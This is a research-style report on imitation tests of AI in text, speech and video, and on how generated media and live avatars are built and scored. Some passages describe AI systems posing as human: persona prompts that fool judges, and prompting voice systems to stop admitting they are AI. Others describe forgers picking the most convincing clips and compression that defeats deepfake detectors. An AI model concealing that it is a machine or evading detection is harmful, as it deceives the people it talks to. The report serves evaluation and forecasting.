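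The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which was right 89% of the time when it saw only the witness's side of each chat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. Smaller and older models did no better than chance, and GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time, so it tended to mistake the machine for the person. Reasoning for longer didn't reliably help, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with maximum reasoning effort than with none.

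The averages hide a difference between GPTZero and the language models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time against witnesses without the persona, but 59% of the time against those with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. The persona therefore fools strong AI judges almost as well as it fools people.

GPTZero's accuracy barely changed with the persona. It estimates how likely a language model would be to produce each word given the words before it, and classifies text that is too predictable as machine-written. Acting like a shy teenager doesn't remove this statistical pattern. ELIZA isn't a language model, so its text lacks the pattern, and GPTZero was right about it only 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified ELIZA every time.

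Hager and colleagues report a score of 55% for human judges, but it is not directly comparable with the AI judges' scores. It appears to come from the people who held the original conversations, since the benchmark takes its data from their games. Those people had limited time and two chats to keep up, but they could choose their questions. The AI judges had no time limit and no control over the questions. The best AI judges may also have had an unfair advantage, because they are newer than the witnesses and may have seen text by those witnesses in training. All the transcripts with a persona use the same one.

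Whether AI passes as human depends on who or what is judging. GPTZero's 89% accuracy corresponds to a pass rate of about 11% for the AI witnesses, on many of the same conversations in which people did little better than chance. The text result still stands because the imitation milestone concerns human judges, but the rules of a forecasting question should specify whether judges may use a detector. If they may, the date for text could be years later, unless someone builds a witness designed to beat detectors before then.

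Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected behaviour from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Conversation was only one of their six tasks. The others were captioning images, associating words, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look. Because the gap in the title covers more than conversation, a forecaster should use the conversation results separately.

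### Speech from nine systems

In February 2026, Li et al. published the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person talking and reply aloud. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and six systems from Chinese developers.

Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions talked with the systems in a recording studio. In pilot runs the systems kept saying that they were AI assistants, so the researchers tried three ways to prevent this. In some conversations the volunteer opened with a personal opinion, for example that showering in the morning makes no sense. In others the system received a role, such as the volunteer's mother hearing about a bad exam mark. In the rest it received both a role and an instruction to talk more like a human. Every system heard the same opening lines. The researchers then discarded any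 conversation in which the system still revealed that it was an AI, replied in the wrong language or became openly aggressive.

For comparison, the researchers gathered recordings of two people talking, some from existing collections and some they made with the same opening lines. All clips lasted roughly 20 to 60 seconds. People took the test as an online game in English or Chinese. In each round, they listened to five clips, said whether the second speaker in each was a person or a machine, and earned points for correct answers. By 15 September 2025, 397 participants had made 2,968 judgments.

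This was a two-party test using recorded clips, so the results need to be compared with the human baseline. Listeners accepted real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The table shows how often they judged each speaker to be human. The two cloned-voice rows cover computer-generated conversations that the researchers added to make the game harder.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
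|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |
| Cloned voices (Nari Dia) | 38% | not tested |
| Cloned voices (Spark-TTS) | 26% | 37% |
| Real people | 87% | 70% |

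No system came close to 50%, let alone the human baseline. The ranking of the systems is much less certain. Li et al.'s breakdown by clip length covers 967 judgments of the nine systems, or about 60 per system in each language if spread evenly. With so few judgments, the margin of error on Kimi-K1.5's 31% is about 12 points, so Kimi-K1.5 could easily be no better than GPT-4o in English. Even the top of its range, about 43%, is below 50%.

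Listeners were suspicious enough to judge three in ten real speakers of Chinese to be machines. About two-thirds of the judgments were of machine-made voices, and regular players may have noticed this and become more inclined to answer "machine".

### What gave the voices away

Li et al. had 36 graduate students in AI rate clips on 18 features, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The systems scored close to human on remembering earlier parts of the short conversation, replying logically, and pronouncing words correctly.

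The trouble was largely in how the systems spoke. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they paused in few of the places where a person would, and they stressed the wrong words or none. They seldom said "um" or hedged with a word like "probably". Their voices carried little emotion, and listeners couldn't hear them breathe. They also sounded too polite, agreeing, thanking and apologizing more than people do. When a speaker said they planned to spend five days in Korea, a system might reply that this was absolutely amazing. The systems also tended to talk as people write, in well-formed, formal sentences.

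Three experts who knew which clips came from machines reviewed the ratings afterwards and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on the five-point scale, so the final scores may partly reflect what experts expect a machine to get wrong. The broad finding is still plausible, because the ordinary listeners, who didn't know which clips were which, rejected the same systems. Li et al. also compared pass rates with reasoning scores for the four systems that had both and found almost no correlation (0.05). Four systems are too few to prove anything, but the result fits with the text tests.

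The cloned voices help separate the sound of a voice from the rest of the conversation. Li et al. had two speech generators read scripts in copies of the volunteers' voices. Some scripts were lightly edited from real conversations, and others were written by GPT-4o. They left about a fifth of a second between turns and added background noise. Listeners identified these clips correctly 64% of the time, compared with 84% for the clips of the nine systems.

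In English, real people passed as human 87% of the time, the better set of cloned voices 38%, and the eight systems that spoke English 20% on average. If the scripts the cloned voices read are roughly as good as real talk, about 49 of the 67 points between people and the average system come from how the voice sounds, and 18 from everything else. This division is rough because the generators produced each line separately, so a cloned speaker couldn't react to the tone of the previous line, which is arguably a failure of conversation as well as of sound. Still, it suggests that better speech generation alone could raise pass rates considerably.

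The test also measured whether listeners could tell cloned voices from real ones, and they mostly could. But the clones read short lines in a generic conversation and came from two generators available in 2025, and the listeners knew they were listening for machines. Someone who picks up the phone and hears a relative's voice has no such warning, so the test provides little evidence about that kind of fraud.

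AI models judged speech poorly unless they were trained for the task. Nine general-purpose models averaged 45% accuracy on a mix of real, machine and cloned conversations, compared with 73% for people, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labeled almost every conversation human. An OpenAI audio model recognized 96% of real conversations but fewer than 1% of cloned ones. Li et al. then trained a judge on the 18 features. It was right 96% of the time overall and on 93% of the cloned conversations, a type absent from its training data. As with text, machine speech differs from human speech in ways that people miss.

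### What listening leaves untested

Li et al.'s listeners overheard a conversation between the witness and someone else. The volunteers in the studio wanted a natural conversation, so they weren't trying to expose the machine. In a live voice test, the judge could whisper, stay silent, talk over the witness, change language mid-sentence or ask it to hum a tune. None of the 2,968 judgments tested how a system handles any of that.

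The editing also removed some of the hardest parts of conversation. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid slow responses. They also filtered out many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't do this and the interruptions would have revealed who was human. These choices made sense for comparing voices and words fairly, but they hid the weaknesses of a cascade, and the same editing would hide most of a full-duplex system's improvement on them.

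Most of this suggests that the same nine systems would have done worse on a live call with an informed judge. But some features of a call could have helped them. A judge who has to think of what to say next has less attention for a missing breath or a misplaced stress, and a poor telephone line could hide both. Li et al. found no significant link between clip length and listeners' accuracy, but their clips were all under a minute, so this doesn't show how ten minutes of talk would affect accuracy.

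The voice systems date from 2024 and 2025, so a 2027 forecast based on the 31% figure relies on an old result from a test that was probably easier than the one the forecaster cares about. Newer systems are likely to score higher on the same kind of recorded test, but a live test would probably lower the score, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. The text results suggest that scores can change quickly, since the persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate, and Li et al. gave the voice systems much simpler instructions than that persona.

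The table gives the best result for each kind of test. Two-party and three-party rates aren't directly comparable.

| Medium | Test type | Best pass rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Two-party, live, public online | 49.7% (GPT-4); real people 66% | October 2023 |
| Text | Two-party, live, with persona | 77% (GPT-4o) | in the PNAS paper, May 2026 |
| Text | Three-party, live, 5 minutes | 73% (GPT-4.5 with persona) | preprint 2025, PNAS May 2026 |
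| Text | Three-party, live, 15 minutes | at least 50% (GPT-5) | May 2026 |
| Text | Transcript pairs, judged by GPTZero | about 11% (all AI witnesses together) | 2026 |
| Voice | Two-party, recorded clips of AI conversation | 31% (Kimi-K1.5, English); real people 87% | judgments to September 2025, published February 2026 |
| Voice | Two-party, recorded clips of cloned voices | 38% (Nari Dia, English); real people 87% | judgments to September 2025, published February 2026 |
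| Voice | Live call with an informed judge | not tested in any of these studies | none |

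## Measuring the quality of generated video

Generated video has come closer to matching real footage than any of the voice systems came to matching human speech. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed people silent clips from Veo 3, Google's video generator. Viewers took the clips for real footage 57% of the time, compared with 64% for actual real footage. But the clips lasted only about ten seconds, and the people in them didn't have to answer questions.

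### How a model makes a clip

A text-to-video model generates video from a written description, called a prompt. Most current models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time until a clip is left.

The first step is compression, because raw video is very large. Five seconds at 768 × 512 pixels and 24 frames a second is 120 frames with three colour values per pixel, or about 142 million numbers. Developers train an encoder network that compresses video into far fewer numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds it. Sarfraz and colleagues give the example of Lightricks' LTX-Video model, which compresses video by a factor of 192. For the five-second clip, that leaves about 737,000 numbers, called latents, and the rest of the model works only on those.

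The second step is denoising. In training, developers mix the latents of a real clip, *x*, with random noise, *ε*:

*z* = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*ε*

When *t* is 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and when *t* is 1 it is pure noise. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict *v* = *ε* − *x*, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise, runs the network, and takes a small step the opposite way, from *z* to *z* − Δ*t*·*v*. It repeats this, often dozens of times. From pure noise, the network's best guess at the clip is a blurred average of everything the clip could be, and each step narrows the possibilities. This version of diffusion is called flow matching. HeyGen, which sells talking avatars of real people, uses it in the model described in its paper *Avatar V* (2026).

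The network is usually a transformer, the design behind chatbots. It divides the latents into small patches of space and time. In many models every patch can use information from every other, so a face in the first second can influence the face in the fifth.

The prompt comes in during denoising. A text encoder turns the words into numbers that the network uses at every step. To make the result follow the prompt closely, the software typically runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

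*v* = *v*(no prompt) + *w*·[*v*(prompt) − *v*(no prompt)]

Setting *w* = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. A larger *w* gives clips that match the prompt better but vary less. The same network can also take a picture as the first frame, or a recording of someone whose likeness it should copy.

Veo 3 generates background noise and lip-synced dialogue along with the picture. Joint models of this type denoise compressed audio and compressed video together, so the sound of a syllable and the shape of the lips develop at the same time. Avatar V instead starts from finished speech and generates video of a person to match it.

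Finally, the decoder turns the latents back into pixels. Older systems made a few key frames, then used a series of other networks to fill in the missing frames and raise the resolution. LTX-Video's decoder also does the last of the denoising and needs no separate upscaler.

### Why long, consistent and plausible clips are hard

If every patch in a video draws on every other patch, a clip three times as long needs nine times as many comparisons. To reduce this computation, developers make long videos in chunks, each of which continues from the previous one. HeyGen has described a real-time system that does this for videos of any length without using more memory. But the model can only match a new chunk to what it still has in view, and small errors carry over from chunk to chunk. According to a HeyGen press release carried by Business News This Week (2026), the company's latest model, Avatar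 6, can take about 30 seconds into account, compared with about three before.

Consistency is hard because these models don't normally keep a list of the people and objects in the scene. If a cup goes behind a chair for four seconds, the model has to recover its shape and colour from earlier patches. Faces are especially difficult, since people notice tiny changes in them. Xiao (2026), in *What's new at HeyGen*, writes that when AI generates pictures of the same person in different outfits, the face usually changes slightly each time.

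Physical plausibility is hard for a related reason. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated clip in which juice pours from a dispenser into a glass while the level in the dispenser stays the same. The method described above has no mechanism for tracking how much juice there is. The level also covers few pixels, so a model that gets it wrong but draws a convincing stream probably receives only a small penalty in training.

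### Automatic scores

The oldest of the common yardsticks is an automatic score for a whole batch of clips. The best known is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognize actions turns every clip into a list of numbers, or features, and the score is the distance between the features of real clips (r) and generated ones (g):

FVD = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵍ|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ᵍ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ᵍ)^½)

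Here *μ* is the average of the features, *Σ* is their covariance, which measures how much each feature varies and how they vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose that single feature is the amount of movement, and that real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 has too little variety and scores 1. One whose clips average 6 with a standard deviation of 2 has slightly too much movement and also scores 1. The score doesn't distinguish the two faults, and it can't grade a single clip or show whether anyone would believe the clip is real. Shi and colleagues add that automatic scores often depend on the network that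 extracts the features, react to surface details, and match human judgments only weakly.

Benchmark suites score many qualities of a video separately. VBench's measures include whether the subject and background stay consistent, whether the picture flickers, how smooth the motion is and how attractive the frames are. But a clip can score well on all of these and still be obviously fake. Its motion can be smooth and its subject consistent even if a person barely moves or a dispenser never empties as it is used.

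Shi and colleagues tested how well VBench predicts people's realism ratings of generated video. Fifty people watched clips from five generators. Viewers who judged a clip to be AI-generated rated its realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 5 for each viewer who thought it was real. Of the 300 generated clips, 55% had an average rating above 3, so always guessing "above 3" would be right 55% of the time. A model that used seven VBench measures to predict which clips scored above 3 was right 60% of the time, and a model that used only the viewers' eye movements was right 71% of the time.

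A benchmark suite can rank generators better than it ranks single clips. *Wow, wo, val!* (2026) presents a benchmark for generated videos of robots, and the generators that scored higher on it fooled people more often. That evidence is thin, since only 13 people took part.

### Blind votes and what a rating means

The remaining yardstick is human preference. In an arena, a voter sees two clips made from the same prompt, doesn't know which model made which, and picks the better one. The site then turns the votes into ratings, often with the Elo system from chess. If one model leads another by *D* points, the system expects it to win a vote with probability

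*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so *P* is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The higher-rated model still loses more than a third of the votes. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating lead. HeyGen reports that in its own comparisons people preferred Avatar 6 to two general video models, Kling 4.0 (54.9% of the time) and Seedance 2.5 (72.4%). Those rates correspond to leads of about 34 and 168 points. Elo would therefore put Kling about 133 points ahead of Seedance and expect it to win 68% of votes between the two, without any direct comparison. This assumes that preferences add up across models, which may not be true when one model is better at faces and another at scenery.

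Ratings mislead forecasters mostly because they are relative. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change how any two models compare, so no particular rating means that people can't tell the clips from real ones. Voters also choose the clip they prefer, not the one they believe is real, and may pick the better-lit clip while knowing that both are fake. Tavus claims that people prefer its avatars' faces two to one, which is a lead of about 120 points, yet its earlier avatar, with one of those faces, fooled only one person in 41 on a live call. Some developers now also train directly on preferences, which could raise a model's rating without making its clips much harder to identify as fake. The last stage of Avatar V's training, for example, uses human feedback.

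The votes can be unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite a survey of how researchers evaluate generated video, which found that the number of prompts varied by orders of magnitude and that researchers usually recruited the voters themselves. Raw win rates are also biased when some models mostly face weak opponents.

An arena would tell a forecaster more if real footage were one of the competitors and voters had to say which clip was real.

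### Clips from 2022 to 2026

The table combines figures from Sarfraz and colleagues' review of video models and ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026) with Google's specifications for its two earlier models.

| Date | System | Clip length | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imagen Video (Google) | about 5 seconds | high definition, 24 frames a second | none |
| 2023 | Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 2 to 4 seconds | up to 1024 × 576 | none |
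| 2024 | LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 5 seconds in the example given | 768 × 512 | none |
| 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | 8 seconds | up to 1080p | background sound and lip-synced speech |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 3 to 15 seconds | 720p, or 1080p and 4K after upscaling | lip-synced speech |

The clearest change is sound, which none of the models up to 2024 in the table had. Resolution is a poor measure of progress, since Imagen Video already produced high-definition video in 2022 and the basic output of Google's model in November 2026 is 720p. Almost all of the improvement is in what the pixels show, which the table doesn't measure.

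Past growth in clip length is a poor basis for forecasting when generators will reach the ten minutes of a serious video test. Clips grew from about four seconds to 15 in roughly three years, doubling about every 19 months, and would reach ten minutes around 2035 if that continued. But the trend depends on whether one counts demonstrations or products, since OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute when it announced its model Sora in February 2024. Avatar generators, which only have to show one person talking, are already no longer limited to short clips. HeyGen says Avatar V can produce video of any length from one reference recording and a soundtrack.

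Adding each year's best arena rating to the series wouldn't make the years comparable. Leaderboards have different voters, prompts and competitors, so 1,200 points on one doesn't equal 1,200 on another, and ratings on a single leaderboard can shift when new models join. To compare a 2022 model with a 2026 one, people would have to vote between the two directly, or between pairs in a chain of models that connects them. The series supports only the modest conclusion that short clips went from silent to talking in four years, which isn't enough to date the imitation milestone.

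### Can people tell which clips are real?

Tests that include real footage measure more directly whether generated video can pass as real. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people with no professional experience in AI or video production the same 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants could watch each clip as many times as they liked, and labeled it "real" or "AI-generated". They were right 60% of the time.

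| Type of clip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Still picture brought to life (LTX-Video) | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| Real video extended beyond its frame (Wan VACE) | 49% |
| Made from text alone (Veo 3) | 43% |

Sarfraz and colleagues treat these as differences between techniques, but each technique used a different model, so Veo 3 may just have been the best generator. The study also used only six clips of each generated type. Its averages imply that viewers answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time, which doesn't fit its claim that they were generally inclined to suspect AI. They were suspicious of nature scenes, however, and identified real ones as real only 48% of the time.

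*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) used a setup closer to misinformation. Nine generators were given the first frame of real footage of events such as wars and disasters and continued the scene. Twenty reviewers, who didn't know where each clip came from, labeled it real, generated or uncertain. They correctly labeled real footage 72% of the time and generated clips 60% of the time.

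Generators varied widely around the average. Reviewers took Seedance 2.0 clips for real 52% of the time and Kling clips 48%, but only 20% for OmniWeaving, an open-source model. All 20 reviewers found the open-source generators easier to spot than the commercial ones. Even Seedance was 20 points below the rate for real footage.

Runway, a company that makes video generators, tested its own model Gen-4.5 on 1,043 people, who each saw ten real and ten generated clips of five seconds. They were right 57.1% of the time. The company claims that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference, because only 99 people got at least 15 of the 20 right. But someone who judges 70% of clips correctly on average would fall short of 15 more than half the time. If everyone had the average accuracy of 57.1%, about 8% would still reach 15 by luck, close to the 9.5% who did. The average accuracy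 is more useful, and over nearly 21,000 answers it is a small but clear margin above chance. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognized 60% of the clips from a Runway model, which roughly agrees with the company's result, though their clips and rules were different.

How researchers choose the clips also matters. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers make several versions of each clip and keep the best. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of people's confidence in spotting generated video, screened its clips for realism, tested 58 candidates on 100 people and kept 42, half of them generated. Runway generated every clip once and edited nothing. The best clips are the better guide to the risk of fake news, because a forger can discard the failures. In Liang and colleagues' test, 633 of about 16,000 generated clips fooled all five reviewers who saw them. That is only 4%, but it would give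 a forger plenty of clips to use. Someone using a live avatar on a video call can't discard failures, so Runway's method is the better guide to that case.

The studies don't show viewers' accuracy falling as models improve. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers were right 60% of the time in 2025. In an October 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, 40 people judging real clips and clips from Veo 3.1, a newer version of the Google model, were right 78% of the time. But the newer test made it harder for the generator to fool viewers, because its scenes came from a collection of filmed physics demonstrations and viewers watched every clip twice before answering. Such differences in design are large enough to hide an improvement in the models. Measuring a trend would require using the same clips, instructions and kind of viewer every year and changing only the generator.

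Software was no better than people at spotting these clips. Liang and colleagues tried seven specialized detectors, whose average score for each generator ranged from 44% to 57%, where 50% is guessing. Detectors built on language models that can watch video did better on some clips. But the share of generated clips they flagged fell on average from 46% to 1.4% when the researchers compressed and shrank the videos, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge, as might happen on social media. In typed chats, GPTZero could catch models that fooled people, so the rules on detectors matter greatly there. For now, allowing detectors would probably have less effect on when AI passes in video.

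### HeyGen's 84%

When HeyGen launched Avatar 6 in November 2026, it claimed in a press release that 84% of participants in a Turing-style test found the avatar as realistic as the person it was based on. The data on its product page do not match that claim.

HeyGen showed people a real recording and an Avatar 6 clip of the same sentence, side by side, and asked which was real. They picked the real one in 57.8% of 270 answers and the avatar in 42.2%. HeyGen doubled the 42.2% to get an "indistinguishability" score of 84.4%. On this scale, random guessing would score 100%. The score isn't a share of participants, and nobody in this test rated two clips as equally realistic.

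Suppose again that judges either spot the machine with certainty or guess. A pass rate of 42.2% then means that they spot it in about 16% of trials and guess in the other 84%, which is a good result for the avatar. But with 270 answers, the margin of error is about six points, so the true pass rate could be from 36% to 48%, and the share of trials in which judges guess could be from about 73% to 96%.

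HeyGen also showed clips one at a time. People judged real recordings to be real 78.9% of the time, the avatar with the person's own voice 65.1%, and the avatar with HeyGen's synthetic voice 56.5%. Both avatar figures are above 50% but clearly below the figure for real recordings, so whether the avatars passed depends on the threshold. The synthetic voice seems to have lowered the avatar's score by about nine points, though that is only slightly more than the margin of error.

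The company's previous model gives the only before-and-after comparison among these tests. The technical report *Avatar V* (2026) describes a similar side-by-side test in which annotators picked the real video 77.8% of the time, so the avatar's pass rate was 22.2%. If the two tests used comparable clips and judges, the pass rate nearly doubled between April and November 2026. HeyGen ran both tests and has an obvious interest in the results.

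In the Avatar V report, at least one of three annotators picked the avatar in 61.1% of cases. This is a much easier standard than the one behind the 22.2% figure. If the annotators chose independently, at least one would pick the avatar in 53% of cases at a 22.2% pass rate, and in 87.5% of cases if the imitation were perfect.

### Tests of physical realism

Viewers are best at telling real videos from AI-generated ones when the videos show physical events. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), people were right about 70.8% of physics videos and 62.0% of professionally made ones. Shi and colleagues found that people looked less at the most eye-catching parts of the picture on a second viewing. In a clip of juice, for example, most people watched the stream the first time and the level in the dispenser the second time.

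Physical mistakes don't spoil every clip. Shi and colleagues collected 300 clips of physics scenes from five generators, and more than half had an average realism rating above the midpoint. But the worst clips scored very low, and one of falling dominoes got the lowest possible rating from everyone who saw it.

A stricter test is whether a robot could do what the video shows. *Wow, wo, val!* used a network trained on real-world data to infer from a video the movements a robot would have to make. A robot could seldom carry out the movements in generated videos. The success rate was 9.88% for Kling and 2.47% for Hailuo, another commercial generator, even though the benchmark had rated most such models highly. A person watching would often miss these errors, so the test is a poor measure of imitation. But it shows that a convincing clip is weak evidence that a model represents the world accurately.

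Sarfraz and colleagues noticed in their pilot work that moving people are also harder than still objects. Google claims that its newest model warps and drifts less over the length of a clip, both of which were problems in earlier models.

### From a clip to a call

The generators in most of these tests could work on the whole clip at once, so they could fit a gesture to the end of a sentence. On a call, the end of the sentence may depend on something the other person hasn't said yet. Griffin-Lite, the Tavus system that 26 of 54 people took for a human, produces its video in 320-millisecond pieces, according to Mediasat, and can't change a piece after sending it.

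Sarfraz and colleagues report that LTX-Video could make five seconds of video in two seconds, faster than the video plays, on one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres. But a caller would notice a two-second wait for every five-second block, and the avatar would be unable to react to anything during the block.

Rewatching a clip seems to help people find its faults, and judges on a video call can't do that. But they can ask the witness to pour a glass of water. A model that can't keep track of juice in a dispenser would then have to generate a difficult clip on demand, which an avatar that sits and reads a script doesn't have to do.

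A recorded-clip result is most useful for estimating how often the picture alone would expose an avatar. Suppose the picture exposes it in 16% of trials, as in HeyGen's side-by-side test, and its timing or answers independently expose it in 40%, an invented figure that only a live test can replace with a measurement. Judges would then have to guess in about 50% of trials (0.84 × 0.60), and half of those guesses would be wrong, for a pass rate of about 25%. Perfect conversation would raise the pass rate to 42%, which is roughly the limit until the picture improves, though a compressed webcam image can hide faults that viewers would notice in HeyGen's 2K footage.

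## Measuring live video conversation

Most of the evidence about live video calls comes from VideoFDB, a benchmark that NVIDIA and David AI published in May 2026, and from Tavus's October study of Griffin-Lite, the research preview of Griffin. Every system available in May scored well below people on VideoFDB, but Griffin-Lite later came much closer. The most likely explanation is a change in how developers build these systems.

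### Why a cascade answers late

Suppose a caller says "I might take the job, but" and looks away to think. A cascade first has to determine whether the caller has finished, and the simplest method is to wait for a silence of a set length. If it waits a quarter of a second, it will often cut in while the caller is thinking. If it waits a full second, every reply will start at least a second after the caller stops speaking. No single setting avoids both faults, because people pause mid-sentence as well as at the end.

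The rest of the chain starts only then. Developers can overlap its steps, so the voice starts before the reply is complete, but each step still needs some output from the one before it.

This is why making one step faster helps little. Tavus says that Phoenix-4.5, its avatar model, turns audio into video in 134 milliseconds. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two cascades, which had median response times of 2.84 and 3.52 seconds. An avatar model that fast would account for less than 5% of the shorter delay.

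The cascades took 2.8 to 3.5 seconds to respond, while people in the same kind of clip took 0.9 seconds, a gap of about 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. The paper mistakenly gives the cascades' full response times as the gap. The corrected gap is still long enough for a caller to ask whether the connection has dropped.

The face fails to react for a different reason. The avatar model in a cascade takes the system's own speech as input and generates matching lip and head movements. While the caller is talking, the system produces no speech, so the avatar model has no input. Developers can fill the gap with blinks and small head movements, but these are unrelated to what the caller is saying.

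A better speech model doesn't solve this. Both cascades in the VideoFDB tests combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native, a speech model that can listen while it talks, with an avatar from either Anam or Keyframe. The avatar still moved only when the system spoke, so it couldn't nod during the caller's turn.

### The full-duplex replacement

According to Mediasat, Griffin has two parts instead of a chain. One continuously takes in the caller's voice and video, updates its interpretation of the conversation more than once a second, and decides whether to speak, wait, nod or murmur. The other turns those decisions into audio and video together.

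This design can act without first detecting the end of a turn. The system can weigh a silence as evidence alongside the caller's expression or gaze. It can nod while the caller is still talking, start a reply early, and stop if the caller carries on.

Griffin's advantage doesn't seem to come from drawing the face faster. Mediasat reports that Griffin-Lite takes 0.43 seconds on average to turn incoming audio into video on an Nvidia H100 chip, about three times as long as Tavus's figure for Phoenix-4.5. Tavus may have measured the two differently, and neither figure covers the whole response. But if they are roughly comparable, the newer system draws the face more slowly and is still far more convincing. It probably gains more by selecting its next action earlier.

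The label "full-duplex" is a poor guide to whether a system works this way. Tavus used it in February 2026 for Phoenix-4, the predecessor of Phoenix-4.5, and said that the model could listen and respond at the same time. On 10 September, Tavus called Phoenix-4.5 the closest AI had ever come to passing the Turing test face to face. Three weeks later, it reported that the system built on Phoenix-4.5 had fooled one person in 41. Readers should check whether "full-duplex" describes a new product's speech, its face or the part that decides what to do.

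Other developers are working on similar designs. NVIDIA's *DyaPlex* describes a single model that listens to a partner, follows the partner's movements, and generates its own speech and movements at the same time. The model outputs body motion that could drive a robot, so a video call would still need another system to draw the person.

### What VideoFDB tests

VideoFDB contains 237 clips from real video calls between two people. The recordings captured each speaker on their own device, so network delays did not distort the timing. Annotators marked one event in each clip and usually kept one to three turns of conversation before it as context.

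There are eleven kinds of event. Four test only whether a system understands what the caller is doing:

- pausing in mid-sentence;
- looking away during a pause;
- coughing, scratching or adjusting their hair;
- interrupting with a gesture or an expression.

Another four test only the system's own behavior, such as murmuring "mm-hm", taking its turn, interrupting, or matching the caller's emotion. The remaining three (laughter, visible emotion and silent backchannels) appear in both sets.

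In each trial, the software plays the caller's side of the clip to the system in real time and records the response. Other AI models transcribe the recording and describe what it shows. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the transcript and descriptions and scores the response from 0 to 5 using written criteria for that kind of event. The system should stay silent if the caller pauses to think, and keep talking if the caller nods. A separate timing score measures how often the system correctly spoke, waited or gave way.

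The table shows how well each system understood the caller. All of them reply in speech, without a face. The researchers also ran each one on the same clips with the video switched off.

| System | Score with video | Score with sound only | Right timing, with video | Median response time, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.20 | not applicable | 90% | 1.40 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (open source) | 3.40 | 3.44 | 73% | 0.72 s |
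| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native | 3.17 | 3.17 | 72% | 3.16 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.84 | 3.03 | 66% | 1.72 s |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime | 2.75 | 2.97 | 72% | 5.40 s |
| VITA-1.5 (open source) | 1.76 | 2.00 | 58% | 0.40 s |

The fastest system, VITA-1.5, had the worst timing of the five, and people were slower than two of the systems. A system that always answers in 0.4 seconds will talk over a caller who pauses to think. Developers who only reduce delay could therefore make an avatar easier to spot as AI.

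None of the systems scored higher overall when it could see the caller, partly because most of them process only one video frame a second, while a gesture or a change of expression can be over in one or two seconds. When the caller interrupts with a gesture, the system should stop within 1.5 seconds. Gemini 3.1 got the timing right in 40% of such clips with video and 60% without it. MiniCPM-o did best at two frames a second, and its speech became increasingly incoherent at higher rates, so raising the frame rate may not solve the problem.

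Mazumdar and colleagues name two other failures. In "captioning collapse", the system describes the caller instead of talking to them. Mini-Omni2, another open-source model, did this in 87% of clips. Answering a sad story with a description of the caller's shirt would quickly expose a system as a machine. In "visual-stream ignorance", the video has almost no effect on the system's answers. When OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini was given video, its answers were close paraphrases of those it gave without it. A judge could expose such a system by holding up three fingers and saying something misleading, such as "as you can see, I've got two".

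The two cascades with avatars took the other set of tests, which measure what a system does during the conversation. Real people scored 3.92 overall, the Anam cascade 2.80 and the Keyframe cascade 2.39. The cascades lost about one point out of five on general conversational fluency. They did much worse at producing suitable nods, smiles and expressions at the right moments, where people scored 3.18, Anam 1.71 and Keyframe 1.13.

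### Griffin-Lite's scores

Griffin-Lite leads both VideoFDB leaderboards, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. It scored 3.73 for understanding the caller, compared with 4.20 for people, and 3.83 for its own behaviour, compared with 3.92 for people. Its behaviour score is about one point higher than the Anam cascade's.

That distance is smaller than the benchmark can reliably measure. The paper's ranges around the human scores extend 0.2 to 0.4 points either way. The researchers also compared scores from three AI models, and any two models' scores were within one point of each other on 77% to 89% of clips. Averaging over many clips removes much of that noise, but not any bias the models share.

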